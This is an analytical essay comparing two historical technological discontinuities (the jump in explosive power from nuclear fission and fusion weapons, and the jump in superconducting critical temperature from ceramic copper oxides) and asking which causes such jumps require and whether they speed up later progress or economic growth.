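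In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified one of the products as barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy as uranium's. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled from Germany to Sweden. Over Christmas she and her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, explained the result by treating the nucleus as a drop of liquid. In a nucleus as heavy as uranium's, the electric repulsion between the protons almost overcomes the forces that hold the drop together, so one extra neutron can make the nucleus stretch and split in two. They calculated that each split releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few electronvolts per atom in a chemical reaction.

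Fission removed Rutherford's objection, because a slow neutron with almost no energy could trigger the release. But each fission still needed a neutron to start it. Heavy nuclei contain a larger share of neutrons than lighter ones, so physicists suspected that the fragments would release some. In the spring of 1939, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris and two groups in New York, one with Fermi and one with Szilard, found that fission does release neutrons. Their estimates ranged from about two to about four per fission, and the modern figure is around 2.5.

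A chain reaction was now plausible. With 2.5 neutrons per fission, *k* exceeds 1 if more than 40% of them cause another fission. Too few do so in a lump of natural uranium, because more than 99% of it is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had worked out the role of uranium-235, thought in 1939 that a bomb was impractical because separating enough of the isotope would take a whole country's industrial effort.

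In the autumn of 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, published a theory of critical mass. He put no numbers into his formulas because physicists had only rough values for the quantities in them, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. Around February 1940 Frisch, who had also moved to Birmingham, asked Peierls what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235. They calculated a critical mass of about one pound. The result astonished both men, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*.

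Frisch and Peierls (1940) wrote up the result for the British government in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. They estimated that a bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and destroy life over an area about the size of a city centre. They thought that supplying the rare isotope would take a few hundred pounds of ordinary uranium. In the Nuclear Museum's online copy of the memorandum, they said they could not estimate the cost reliably but called it "certainly not prohibitive".

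*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), a physicist's reanalysis, finds the memorandum's estimate of critical mass far too low but its reasoning fundamentally sound. The error may have helped the project by making a bomb look much cheaper than it was. The memorandum gave physicists reason to believe that a uranium bomb need not be impossibly large and that the main obstacle was now industrial. Britain set up a committee to study the idea, and its favourable report helped persuade the United States to build the bomb.

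Nobody had yet seen a chain reaction sustain itself. Fermi, now in the United States, planned to achieve one in a pile of natural uranium and graphite. The graphite would slow neutrons, making them much more likely to split uranium-235. His team built a series of small test piles and used them to estimate what *k* would be in a very large one. As the materials and the arrangement improved, the estimate rose from 0.87 in 1941 to slightly more than 1 in the summer of 1942. On 2 December 1942, under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago, the full pile reached a *k* of about 1.0006 and a power of half a watt.

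The pile confirmed that chain reactions worked and that reactors could produce plutonium, a second material for bombs. It was still uncertain whether a bomb would work. Rick Korzekwa notes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) that scientists in the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, made widely varying estimates of the bomb's power, and some expected it to fail. Bets before the first test ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT.

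That test, called Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the explosion was equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki about three weeks later. *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?* (Park, 2023) puts the two bombs at about 15,000 and 21,000 tons and the number of deaths at more than 100,000.

### The size of the jump

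Nuclear weapons raised the record relative effectiveness factor from about 2 to about 4,500, the figure for the Nagasaki bomb. The Hiroshima bomb was less powerful for its weight, at around 3,000. AI Impacts notes that the comparison slightly understates the nuclear advantage, because the nuclear figures include the weight of the whole bomb, while those for chemical explosives include only the explosive.

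AI Impacts puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress, while Grace estimated "something like 6000 years" in 2015, in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. Both estimates come from treating past progress as exponential and counting doublings. Grace explains in a footnote that relative effectiveness had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years and then doubled more than eleven times at once. At two doublings per 1,100 years, or one every 550 years, eleven doublings would take 6,050 years.

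The later figure seems to come from the same method with less rounding. If the best chemical explosive had a factor of 1.8, which also rounds to 2, the factor had risen 3.6-fold from gunpowder's 0.5. That is 1.85 doublings, or one about every 600 years. At that rate, going from 1.8 to 4,500 would take 11.3 doublings, or almost 7,000 years.

The table shows how the result changes with the assumed trend. The third row uses Korzekwa's estimate that chemical explosives improved by 20% in the century before 1945.

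| Trend before 1945 | Years of progress in the jump to 4,500 |
|---|---|
| Exponential, two doublings in 1,100 years | about 6,000 |
| Exponential, from 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,140 years | about 7,000 |
| Exponential, 20% per century | about 4,300 |
| Linear, from 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,140 years | about 4 million |

The difference between 6,000 and 7,000 years is therefore unimportant. Both numbers are large partly because earlier progress was slow. At one doubling every 600 years, an explosive only 20% better than its predecessor would have been about 160 years ahead of the trend, which AI Impacts would have called a large jump.

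### After 1945

After the jump of 1945, explosives also improved much faster than before. By 1960 the best nuclear weapons had a relative effectiveness of about 5 million, more than a thousand times that of the first ones. Relative effectiveness had doubled about ten times in 15 years, or once every 18 months, compared with once every 600 years before the war.

Most of this later progress required another new kind of reaction, fusion, which joins light nuclei. *Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein 2013) cites the weapon designer Theodore Taylor, who wrote in 1987 that pure fission warheads had reached at most about 0.1 kilotons per kilogram. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, so their relative effectiveness was about 100,000. Weapons that also used fusion had reached about 6 kilotons per kilogram, or 6 million. The United States first tested a full-scale fusion device in 1952. On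 these figures, improvements to fission weapons account for a factor of about 20 since 1945, and fusion for a further factor of about 50.

This complicates the claim that a breakthrough starts faster growth. Fission weapons did improve faster than chemical explosives had, and they made fusion weapons possible, since a fission explosion sets off the fusion. But fission alone doesn't account for the whole rise to 5 million, because fusion was a second breakthrough.

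The fast growth then stopped. If Taylor's figure of 6 million is right, the record rose by only about 20% after 1960, as much as chemical explosives had gained in the century before the bomb. Weapons in the American stockpile in 2013 were less powerful for their weight than the record-holders, mostly at or below 2 to 3 million.

Physical limits explain part of this. A kilogram of uranium would release about 17 kilotons if every atom split, and a kilogram of fusion fuel about 50, but no real weapon uses all its fuel or consists only of fuel. Taylor thought American weapons had probably come close to the practical limit. Lack of demand also mattered, because the most efficient weapons were enormous and armed forces preferred smaller ones once missiles became accurate. Wellerstein found that American officials in the early 1960s thought they could reach 7 to 11 kilotons per kilogram in very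 large bombs, but nobody built them.

### Which causes did the jump need?

Grace listed four features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump: a new form of energy, a threshold, a massive investment and a late realization that the weapons were possible. One way to test each explanation is to imagine history without that feature.

Complete fission releases roughly 17 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace's post for AI Impacts, says that no energy source falls between chemical and nuclear ones in energy per kilogram. In the table of fuels she used, the weakest nuclear source holds over a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as the strongest chemical one.

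The jump could not have happened without this gap. The first bombs released only about 1/4,000 of the energy that complete fission of their own weight in uranium would have released. If fission had been only ten times as energetic as TNT, an equally inefficient bomb would have been much weaker than an ordinary one.

But the gap alone doesn't guarantee a jump, because a new method can start out bad and improve gradually. Grace compares the bomb with jet-propelled cars, the first of which were only slightly faster than piston-engined cars. The first nuclear weapon might likewise have been only a little better than TNT, with better ones following year by year. There must be another reason why it was much better from the start.

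Grace's explanation was the critical mass. Too little material produces no explosion, so she argued that feeble nuclear weapons "were basically out". She thought that even if people had known about fission for centuries and worked on it a little each year, they would have gone suddenly from no nuclear weapons to powerful ones.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in a comment that this is "not really true". Nuclear explosions can be almost arbitrarily small. The United States later deployed the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon with a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT, which is less than some chemical explosions in the First World War. A chain reaction must cross a threshold to become self-sustaining, but it can then release very little energy. The Chicago pile crossed *k* = 1 and produced half a watt.

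Another commenter replied that Grace was writing about power per kilogram, not total power. This reply is partly right. The Davy Crockett's projectile weighed about 35 kilograms, so it was about 300 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram, far less than the Nagasaki bomb. But a first nuclear weapon this weak would still have been about 4,500 years ahead of the old trend.

So the threshold was probably not essential to the jump, though it made a very weak first weapon less likely. Whether a weak weapon would have been easier to make matters more. Paul Christiano, in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, argues that making a nuclear weapon weaker or less reliable doesn't make it much cheaper. If he is right, nobody had much reason to build a poor one first, even though physics allowed it.

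Korzekwa offers a related explanation that depends less on physics. The first version of a new technology is usually almost useless, and he regards the bomb as the clearest exception he knows. The Manhattan Project had to produce a practical weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its scientists solved many practical problems before testing anything. With more time and material, they would probably have found it easier to build at least one test device that was useless as a weapon, perhaps because it was too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

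This seems right about the weapon but matters less for the size of the jump. A test device with the same yield as the Nagasaki bomb but ten times the weight would have been no use to an air force, yet it would have released about 450 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. With plentiful material, the record might have risen in two or three large steps over a few years instead of one, but it's hard to see how it could have risen in small steps.

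The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time. About 90% of that went on factories and on producing the bomb materials, according to figures AI Impacts collected. Most of the money was therefore spent on getting enough uranium-235 and plutonium for a few bombs, and getting it early. The project developed several ways of enriching uranium in parallel because nobody knew which would work best.

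With less money, the jump would have come later but would probably have been about as large. Grace notes that later programmes cost much less than the American one. The first Soviet and British bombs, tested in 1949 and 1952, also had yields equivalent to around 20,000 tons of TNT. This is imperfect evidence, because both countries already knew that a bomb could work, and Soviet spies had obtained much of the American design.

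Spending on explosives jumped at the same time as their power. Grace suggests that the jump in power may have caused the spending, rather than the reverse. When a product comes only in a large and expensive size, anyone who wants it must spend a lot. If nuclear weapons came only in powerful versions, a government that wanted one had to pay for a powerful one, and the war made it willing to pay extra to get it sooner. Grace found no similar explanation for the discovery of fission just before the largest war in history, and she treats that timing as a coincidence.

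Technology often improves smoothly because people start each project as soon as it is barely worth doing. If every project gets slightly cheaper each year, anything that is a bargain this year was already worth doing last year, and someone would have done it then. On this account, a very large improvement can still arrive suddenly, but only if it is very expensive.

Although the bomb was sudden and expensive, Grace points out that nobody had earlier considered a nuclear weapon and rejected it as too expensive. Most physicists did not think such weapons were possible until about 1939, and soon after they did, the project seemed worth a noticeable share of national income.

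The late understanding of fission explains the short warning before the bomb better than it explains the size of the jump in power per kilogram. Physicists could easily have known about fission more than four years sooner, if Fermi or anyone who read Noddack had looked for barium in 1934. Governments might then have begun work in peacetime with small budgets, and the world would have had more warning. But the first bomb would still have used nuclear energy and the same scarce materials, so the jump would have been much the same.

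Of the four, only the energy gap looks indispensable. This supports a limited form of the idea that jumps come from fundamental breakthroughs. As Christiano points out, there are only a few kinds of energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear. Fission produced a jump because it made it possible to cross that gap. An equally important scientific discovery in a field without such a gap might not have produced a jump.

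### Power per dollar

Nuclear weapons didn't clearly make explosive power cheaper in 1945. An early bomb cost somewhat more to produce than TNT with the same energy, and much more with development included. AI Impacts divided an estimated $20 billion (in 2014 dollars) among the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of Operation Crossroads, its nuclear tests of July 1946. This comes to about $111,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, roughly ten times the price of TNT and twenty times that of ammonium nitrate, another explosive.

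The evidence behind these numbers is weak. The production cost of a bomb, about $25 million at the time, comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission before take-off whether he knew what his bomb had cost. The prices for chemical explosives come from congressional hearings a generation earlier. A more careful comparison could easily change the result by a factor of two, enough to make either kind of explosive the cheaper one, but it probably wouldn't show a gain close to the 2,000-fold increase in power per kilogram.

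By 1950 American planners regarded nuclear weapons as cheap for their power, according to a Brookings Institution study quoted by AI Impacts, but nobody had properly checked whether they were. Christiano guessed that the weapons took about four years to build and another four to become substantially cheaper than conventional explosives, and he asked readers to correct him.

Costs did eventually fall a long way. In 2013 the United States planned to produce about 3,000 weapons for $60 billion. At a yield of 50,000 tons of TNT equivalent each, that is around $400 per ton, about a fortieth of the production cost in 1945. The estimate is very rough, partly because some of the weapons may have been refurbished older ones. If it is about right, the cost halved every 12 or 13 years on average, while explosive power per kilogram had doubled every 18 months between 1945 and 1960.

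## Ceramic superconductors: the record temperature since 1911

Unlike the atomic bomb, ceramic superconductors came from small laboratories. They raised the record critical temperature from 23 K to 93 K within about a year of the first measurement. They therefore help show which features of the bomb's development are necessary for a sudden jump in technology.

### Why physicists expected a limit near 30 K

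Electrons in an ordinary wire lose energy as heat when they collide with impurities and vibrating atoms, but in a superconductor they lose none. A superconductor also expels magnetic fields from its interior (the Meissner effect). Physicists look for both properties in a new material, because a sudden fall in resistance can have other causes.

John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity in 1957 with what is now called BCS theory. An electron moving through a metal pulls the positively charged atoms slightly towards its path. The atoms are heavy and move back slowly, so the extra positive charge behind the electron briefly attracts another electron. This weak attraction binds electrons into pairs. All the pairs move together, and a collision cannot slow a pair down unless it has enough energy to break it. Above the critical temperature, heat breaks the pairs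 apart.

The theory gives the critical temperature as

*T*c = 1.14 *Θ* *e*^(−1/(*NV*))

Here *Θ* is a temperature that measures how fast the atoms can vibrate, *N* is the density of electrons available for pairing, and *V* is the strength of the attraction. If *Θ* is 300 K, raising *NV* from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the critical temperature from about 2 K to 28 K.

The formula itself allows temperatures above 30 K. The limit came from trade-offs between its three quantities, as *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (Chu, Deng and Lv, 2015) explains. Materials whose atoms vibrate fast tend to be hard, and the attraction is weak in hard materials. If *N* or *V* gets too large, the atoms may rearrange into a different structure, or the material may become magnetic instead of superconducting. Before 1986, theorists estimated that these effects would keep the critical temperature in the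 30s at most. Later accounts often give the limit as about 30 K. One example is AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, which quotes University of Cambridge teaching material.

The limit was an estimate for known kinds of metal, and some physicists expected exceptions. In 1964 William Little and Vitaly Ginzburg separately proposed other ways of pairing electrons that might work above room temperature. Others searched for such materials for years without success. In 1971 two theorists calculated that hydrogen, squeezed hard enough to become a metal, might superconduct at around 100 K.

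### From mercury to niobium-germanium

The record rose from 4.2 K for mercury in 1911 to 23.2 K for a niobium-germanium compound in 1973, a gain of 19 K in 62 years. It rose through a series of metals and metallic compounds, including niobium nitride at 16 K in 1941 and a niobium-tin compound at 18 K in 1954.

For much of this time, physicists followed a rule of thumb from the experimenter Bernd Matthias. He had noticed that critical temperature depends on the average number of outer electrons per atom, with peaks at about 4.75 and 6.4. The niobium-tin and niobium-germanium compounds both average 4.75. The rule worked, but it kept people looking among similar metals.

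Nobody beat niobium-germanium's record for the next 13 years. Chu and colleagues describe a shrinking worldwide effort and many false alarms during that time. Paul Chu's group at the University of Houston set several of the later records, so this is an insider's history, but its main dates agree with those given by the discoverers of the first ceramic.

### The first ceramic

Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller worked at IBM's research laboratory near Zurich, where Müller had spent many years studying oxides. A few oxides were known to superconduct, although oxides seemed poor candidates because most are insulators. Two of the superconducting ones, found in 1973 and 1975, did so at 13 K despite having few mobile electrons.

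In their Nobel lecture, *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, Bednorz and Müller (1987) describe reasoning from the BCS formula. If *N* was small and the critical temperature was still 13 K, then *V* had to be large. An oxide with a similar *V* and more electrons might have a much higher critical temperature. To get a large *V*, they looked for metal ions that distort the cage of oxygen atoms around them, such as some ions of nickel, iron and copper. They hoped that an electron moving through such a material would drag the distortion along, tying it strongly to the atoms' vibrations.

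Bednorz and Müller started in the summer of 1983 with oxides of lanthanum and nickel. For two years, none of their samples superconducted. Bednorz was measuring them in the evenings on another group's equipment, and by 1985 the two had begun to wonder whether the material they were looking for existed.

Late that year, Bednorz read a paper by three French chemists about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper that conducted like a metal. The chemists were interested in it as a catalyst. Bednorz made a series of similar compounds within a day, but a visit by IBM's director of research and a long holiday delayed the measurements until mid-January 1986. The resistance of one sample fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, he and Müller had changed the composition and the heating so that the resistance began to fall at 35 K.

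They were also lucky. They tried to reproduce the French compound, which does not superconduct, but their method instead gave a mixture containing a layered copper oxide that does.

Bednorz and Müller knew that many earlier claims had failed, and they had no instrument to test for the Meissner effect. They published anyway, under the cautious title "Possible High Tc Superconductivity in the Ba-La-Cu-O System". The paper appeared in September 1986, the month their magnetometer was ready. Magnetic measurements soon confirmed the result, but the pair's first audiences were still sceptical.

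Groups in Tokyo, Houston and Beijing, which had kept searching for superconducting oxides, took the paper seriously at once. On 4 December Chu told a conference in Boston that his group had reproduced the result. Koichi Kitazawa of the University of Tokyo then announced that his colleagues had also reproduced it, with both magnetic and electrical measurements, and had identified the superconducting compound.

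### From 35 K to 93 K

When Chu's group put the new material under pressure, its critical temperature rose to 40 K and then to 52.5 K, clearly above the supposed limit. The temperature rose with pressure more than ten times as fast as physicists had seen in metallic compounds. This suggested a way to raise the critical temperature at ordinary pressure, because pressure pushes atoms closer together and using smaller atoms might have the same effect.

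In the first substitutions, strontium in place of barium raised the critical temperature to nearly 40 K, but calcium, which has even smaller atoms, lowered it. Chu also planned to replace lanthanum with yttrium. On 12 January 1987 he filed a patent application that happened to include the right proportions of yttrium, barium and copper, but his laboratory failed to make the compound. That same day, the group saw a magnetic signal of superconductivity at up to 96 K in a lanthanum sample. The signal was gone the next day, and the group failed to reproduce it in two weeks of work.

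On 29 January Chu's former student Maw-Kuen Wu called from the University of Alabama in Huntsville to say that he and his students had made the yttrium mixture, and that its resistance dropped at a temperature above 77 K. Wu took the sample to Houston the next day, eight weeks after the Boston conference. There the two groups confirmed the drop, found the Meissner effect, and measured a critical temperature of about 93 K.

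The idea that led to the yttrium compound was at best half right. The compound's crystal structure differs from that of the lanthanum compound, with two layers of copper and oxygen instead of one and yttrium in a different position. *Ion-size effects on cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (2013) therefore treats the discovery as an accident. It also points out that the analogy between smaller atoms and pressure fails for copper oxides in general, because real pressure raises their highest critical temperature but smaller atoms lower it.

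Nitrogen boils at 77 K, so physicists could now cool a superconductor with liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper and easier to handle than liquid helium. According to the Nobel Prize press release on Bednorz and Müller's award, laboratories in the United States, China, Japan and Europe all passed 90 K in the first few months of 1987, and hundreds were soon working on similar materials. On 18 March more than 2,000 physicists crowded into a 1,200-seat room in New York to hear the latest results.

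### From 93 K to 133 K

At the end of 1987 an industrial physicist told the *Wall Street Journal* that people had put more hours into copper oxides that year than into all superconductors in the previous 75 years. He concluded that researchers would already have found anything much better than the yttrium compound. On 22 January 1988 a Japanese newspaper reported superconductivity at up to 105 K in a copper oxide containing bismuth. The report gave no recipe, but Chu's group reproduced the result in three days.

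In February Zhengzhi Sheng and Allen Hermann, at the University of Arkansas, found superconductivity at about 120 K in a thallium compound. Their university had no reputation in the field. An IBM laboratory soon made a purer version with a critical temperature of 125 K, a record that lasted five years.

In the main families of ceramic superconductors, the critical temperature peaks at three layers of copper and oxygen and then falls. In the bismuth family, compounds with one, two and three layers had critical temperatures of about 22, 80 and 110 K. Several theorists expected more layers to raise the temperature further, and one group predicted room-temperature superconductivity in a thallium compound with ten layers.

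In April 1993 Andreas Schilling and colleagues in Zurich reached about 133 K with a compound containing mercury, which as a pure metal had been the first material in the series. Other laboratories took several weeks to reproduce the result because the chemistry was difficult.

### The size of the jump

The table gives the main records at ordinary pressure up to 1993, with the jumps that AI Impacts calculated.

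| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K | 14 years |
| 1973 | Niobium-germanium | 23.2 K | |
| 1986 | Lanthanum copper oxide | 35 K | 26 years |
| 1987 | Yttrium copper oxide | 93 K | 140 years |
| 1988 | Bismuth copper oxide | 105 K | 10 years |
| 1988 | Thallium copper oxide | 125 K | |
| 1993 | Mercury copper oxide | 133 K | |

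The yttrium compound raised the record by 58 K, which would have taken 141 years at the earlier rate of 0.41 K a year. Subtracting the one year that had passed gives a jump of 140 years.

The rate of 0.41 K a year includes the first ceramic, since it is the average from mercury in 1911 to 35 K in 1986. Between 1911 and 1973, the record rose by 0.306 K a year. At that rate, the step from 23.2 to 35 K would have taken about 38.5 years. It came after 13 years without a new record, so it put the record about 26 years ahead of the earlier trend. Grace did not count this jump as robust because the earlier trend was uneven, and she thought the first ceramic was surprising mainly because of the theory. If the lanthanum and yttrium compounds count as one event, the record went from 23.2 to 93 K in 14 years, a jump of about 214 years.

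All these figures are based on a straight-line trend. An exponential curve through the records of 1911 and 1973 rises by about 2.8% a year and reaches 33 K in 1986, which puts the first ceramic only about two years ahead of the trend. On the same curve, the yttrium compound was about 34 years ahead, not enough for AI Impacts to call the jump large. The nuclear jump is thousands of years whether the trend is linear or exponential.

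The straight line does fit the old records better than the exponential curve. For 1954, when the actual record was 18 K, the line gives 17 K and the curve gives 14 K. AI Impacts therefore had good reason to use the line, but the size of this jump is much less certain than that of the nuclear one.

### Why the record jumped

The copper oxides were a new class of superconductor, and without them the record would have risen much more slowly. The next important discovery outside that class was magnesium diboride, which reached 39 K in 2001, when the old straight-line trend would have been at 32 K. Some iron compounds reached about 55 K in 2008. Even these two discoveries might have come later if the copper oxides had not drawn so many people into the field.

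The size of the jump depended on which copper oxide people found first, not only on the materials being new. Critical temperatures have no gap like the one between chemical and nuclear energy, and some copper oxides superconduct at 8 K, others at 40, 70 or 134 K. If people had found the mercury compound first, in 1986, the record would have gone from 23 to 133 K, equal to about 345 years of progress at the earlier rate.

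Grace wondered whether there was a good reason for the least surprising copper oxide to be discovered first. She guessed that there are many unremarkable ones, which become famous only if people find them before the better ones. In one case that fits her guess, two groups found a bismuth compound in the summer of 1987 that superconducts below 8 K. Hardly anyone followed it up, although it belonged to the family that broke the record six months later.

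But chance alone probably didn't produce the order of discovery. Chu and colleagues sort the copper oxides into seven families. If people had found the families in random order, we would expect about 2.6 of them (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7) to have set a new high for copper oxides. Five did, and the chance of at least five in a random order is only about 4%. The likely reasons are that each discovery suggested where to look next, and that the mercury compound was harder to make. So the actual search spread the rise over more steps than a random one would have.

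Ceramic superconductors also had no equivalent of a critical mass. A copper oxide superconducts only once it is missing a minimum number of electrons. In the lanthanum compound, this minimum is about 5% of the number of copper atoms. Above it, the critical temperature rises gradually from a low value to 35 K at about 15%.

The belief in a limit near 30 K probably delayed the discovery, though it is hard to say by how much. Chemists in Bordeaux had studied layered copper oxides by 1973, and others in the Soviet Union by 1979, with catalysis in mind. If any of them had cooled the right sample far enough, copper oxides could have set the temperature record years earlier. But BCS theory also helped, because Bednorz and Müller used it to choose their materials. They give a simpler reason for abandoning metallic compounds: nobody had improved on them since 1973.

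Few people were looking for superconducting oxides before 1986, which also affected the timing of the breakthrough more than its size. French chemists had already made a copper oxide close to the right one but did not know what to look for. The physicists of 1939, by contrast, understood fission but lacked the materials for a bomb.

The jump also didn't require much money. Bednorz and Müller worked for more than two years with mostly shared equipment, and only a handful of groups were involved when the record reached 93 K. The great increase in effort came afterwards, so it may explain why the bismuth and thallium compounds followed so quickly, but not the largest step.

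The later steps were so fast because almost any materials laboratory could join in. A typical recipe is to grind several powders together, heat them to around 800 or 900 °C, press them into a pellet and heat them again. Laboratories needed none of the scarce materials that a fission bomb requires, so they confirmed the yttrium compound within weeks.

The ceramics share only two features of the nuclear jump: something new was discovered and, in a loose sense, people realized late that it was possible. They are good evidence that a jump can happen without a threshold or a giant project. They are weaker evidence that fundamental breakthroughs usually cause jumps, because an equally new class of materials with a top critical temperature of 35 K would have caused almost no jump.

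### The record since 1993

Higher temperatures soon required higher pressures. Chu's group and its collaborators squeezed the mercury compound to about 30 gigapascals, or 300,000 times normal air pressure, and its critical temperature rose to 164 K, above the 160 K that a chemist had argued a few years earlier was the limit for copper oxides. That remained the record at any pressure until 2015, when a group in Germany reported 203 K in a compound of hydrogen and sulphur at about 150 gigapascals. In 2019 a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen reached 260 K, or −13 °C, at 190 gigapascals.

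The hydrogen compounds are superconductors of the kind that BCS theory describes. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so its atoms vibrate very fast and *Θ* is high, as in the calculations of 1971. The supposed limit of 30 K was therefore far too low for materials under pressure, and probably too low at ordinary pressure as well. *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?*, from the Centro de Física de Materiales, puts the likely maximum at 100 to 120 K, based on a machine-learning screen of 100 million compounds and calculations for about 20,000 metals. This maximum comes from the same trade-off between fast vibrations and strong attraction that physicists had in mind before 1986, but the new estimate is three or four times as high as theirs. Most compounds near it are unstable and would therefore be very hard to make.

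After forty years of work, physicists still have no agreed theory of superconductivity in copper oxides. They still disagree about basic questions, such as whether the pseudogap, another quantum state in these materials, helps superconductivity or competes with it. McRae (2026), in *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors*, reports new evidence that it competes. The lack of a theory may be one reason for the long pause after 1993. Physicists had no way to calculate which copper oxide would superconduct at a higher temperature than the mercury compound, whereas Frisch and Peierls could work out roughly how much uranium a bomb would need.

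Several claims of much higher temperatures have failed. A group led by Ranga Dias at the University of Rochester reported superconductivity at 15 °C under extreme pressure in 2020, and at 21 °C under much lower pressure in 2023. The journal *Nature* published both papers, then retracted the first after almost two years and the second after eight months.

In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducted above 100 °C at ordinary pressure. The recipe was simple, so laboratories around the world tried it. Within about a month they traced the drop in resistance to a copper sulphide impurity and found that pure samples were insulators. The yttrium compound had also been easy to copy, which let laboratories confirm it within weeks. Very few laboratories can repeat measurements at extreme pressure, so errors in those measurements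 can last longer.

Nickel oxides have had more lasting success. In 2019, researchers at Stanford found the first superconducting one, which worked only below about 15 K. In 2023 a Chinese group reported superconductivity at about 80 K, under pressure, in an oxide of lanthanum and nickel, the two metals Bednorz and Müller had started with forty years earlier. Thin films of similar compounds have since superconducted above 40 K at ordinary pressure. These discoveries are important to physicists, but none has come near the record.

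The record at ordinary pressure rose in March 2026. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Chu's group, reports 151 K in the mercury compound of 1993. The researchers squeezed tiny crystals to between 10 and 30 gigapascals, which raised the critical temperature above 150 K, cooled them to 4.2 K, and then released the pressure quickly. Most of the increase remained, perhaps because defects in the crystal hold it in its altered state.

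The 151 K figure is the temperature at which the resistance begins to fall steeply, not where it reaches zero. Four crystals gave values between 139 and 151 K, depending on the conditions. When the team took one crystal out of the pressure cell for magnetic tests, its critical temperature was about 140 K, still above the old record, and most of its volume was superconducting. Another crystal once gave a signal at 172 K, which the team could not reproduce. Dumé (2026), in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature*, reports that the improved state lasts at least three days at 77 K but degrades if the crystal warms above 200 K.

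*Evidence for superconductivity at 190 K in a pressure-overdoped cuprate* (Mark, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports magnetic signs of superconductivity at 190 K in a bismuth-based copper oxide squeezed to 60 gigapascals. Samples under less even pressure showed no such rise in critical temperature, which the team attributes to damage from uneven stress. If other groups confirm the result, it will be the highest critical temperature of any copper oxide, though still well below that of the best hydrogen compounds.

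### A new rate or a short burst?

AI Impacts found that the record rose by 5.7 K a year after the jump, up from 0.41 K a year before it. Grace saw the ceramics as a striking case of a new technology bringing a new rate of progress more than a jump. But the 5.7 K figure seems to depend on the last point in AI Impacts' data, a hydrogen-sulphur compound from 2015. The rise from 35 K in 1986 to that compound's 203 K averages 5.8 K a year. The compound works only under enormous pressure, and it belongs to a different class of superconductor. Much of the rise after 1993 therefore came from a separate breakthrough, as fusion was for nuclear weapons.

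At ordinary pressure, the pace looks very different:

| Period | Record at start and end | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1911–1973 | 4.2 to 23.2 K | 0.31 K |
| 1973–1986 | 23.2 to 35 K | 0.9 K |
| 1986–1988 | 35 to 125 K | 45 K |
| 1988–1993 | 125 to 133 K | 1.6 K |
| 1993–2026 | 133 to 151 K | 0.55 K |

The record rose by 116 K between 1986 and 2026, or 2.9 K a year, which is seven times the old rate. That average does not reflect a lasting change of rate, because more than three-quarters of the gain came in the first two years. Since 1993 the record has risen by an average of 0.55 K a year, not much above the old rate, and the whole increase since then came from a single result.

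Beginning in 1987, the record temperature at ordinary pressure climbed very steeply for a short time, then continued rising at something like its old rate. It has remained far above the old trend, which at 0.41 K a year would have reached only about 51 K by 2026.

The case for a faster rate is stronger if records at any pressure count. The record rose from 164 K in 1994 to 260 K in 2019, or 3.8 K a year, though it did not change for the first 21 of those years. The copper oxides may have contributed to this rise, because they brought people and money into the field, but the idea behind the hydrogen compounds predates the discovery of copper oxide superconductors.

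Progress in useful superconductors may also not have tracked the record temperature. Although the mercury compound's critical temperature was 40 K higher, Chu and colleagues still considered the yttrium compound and its close relatives the best copper oxides for applications in 2015. These materials are physically tougher and still superconduct well in strong magnetic fields.

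## What fission and superconductors did to economic growth

World growth sped up sharply soon after the first nuclear bombs, as the third part of the claim predicts. The table gives average annual output growth from Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003).

| Period | World | World, per person | United States | Western Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 1.30% | 3.94% | 2.11% | 2.44% |
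| 1913–1950 | 1.82% | 0.88% | 2.84% | 1.19% | 2.21% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90% | 2.92% | 3.93% | 4.79% | 9.29% |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05% | 1.41% | 2.94% | 2.21% | 2.71% |

World economic growth rose by about three percentage points after 1950. About one of those points came from population growth, which rose from 0.93% to 1.93% a year.

The ceramic superconductors of 1987 fall in the middle of Maddison's last period, so his averages can't show a change. De Long's series has a figure for every fifth year. It gives world growth of 4.0% a year from 1975 to 1985 and 4.1% from 1985 to 1995, which is practically no difference. (De Long's rates are higher than Maddison's because he tries to count the value of new kinds of goods.)

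Philippon, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), finds only one break in the American productivity trend over 130 years. It came around 1930, after factories and homes had adopted electricity on a large scale, and he finds no break in 1945 or 1987.

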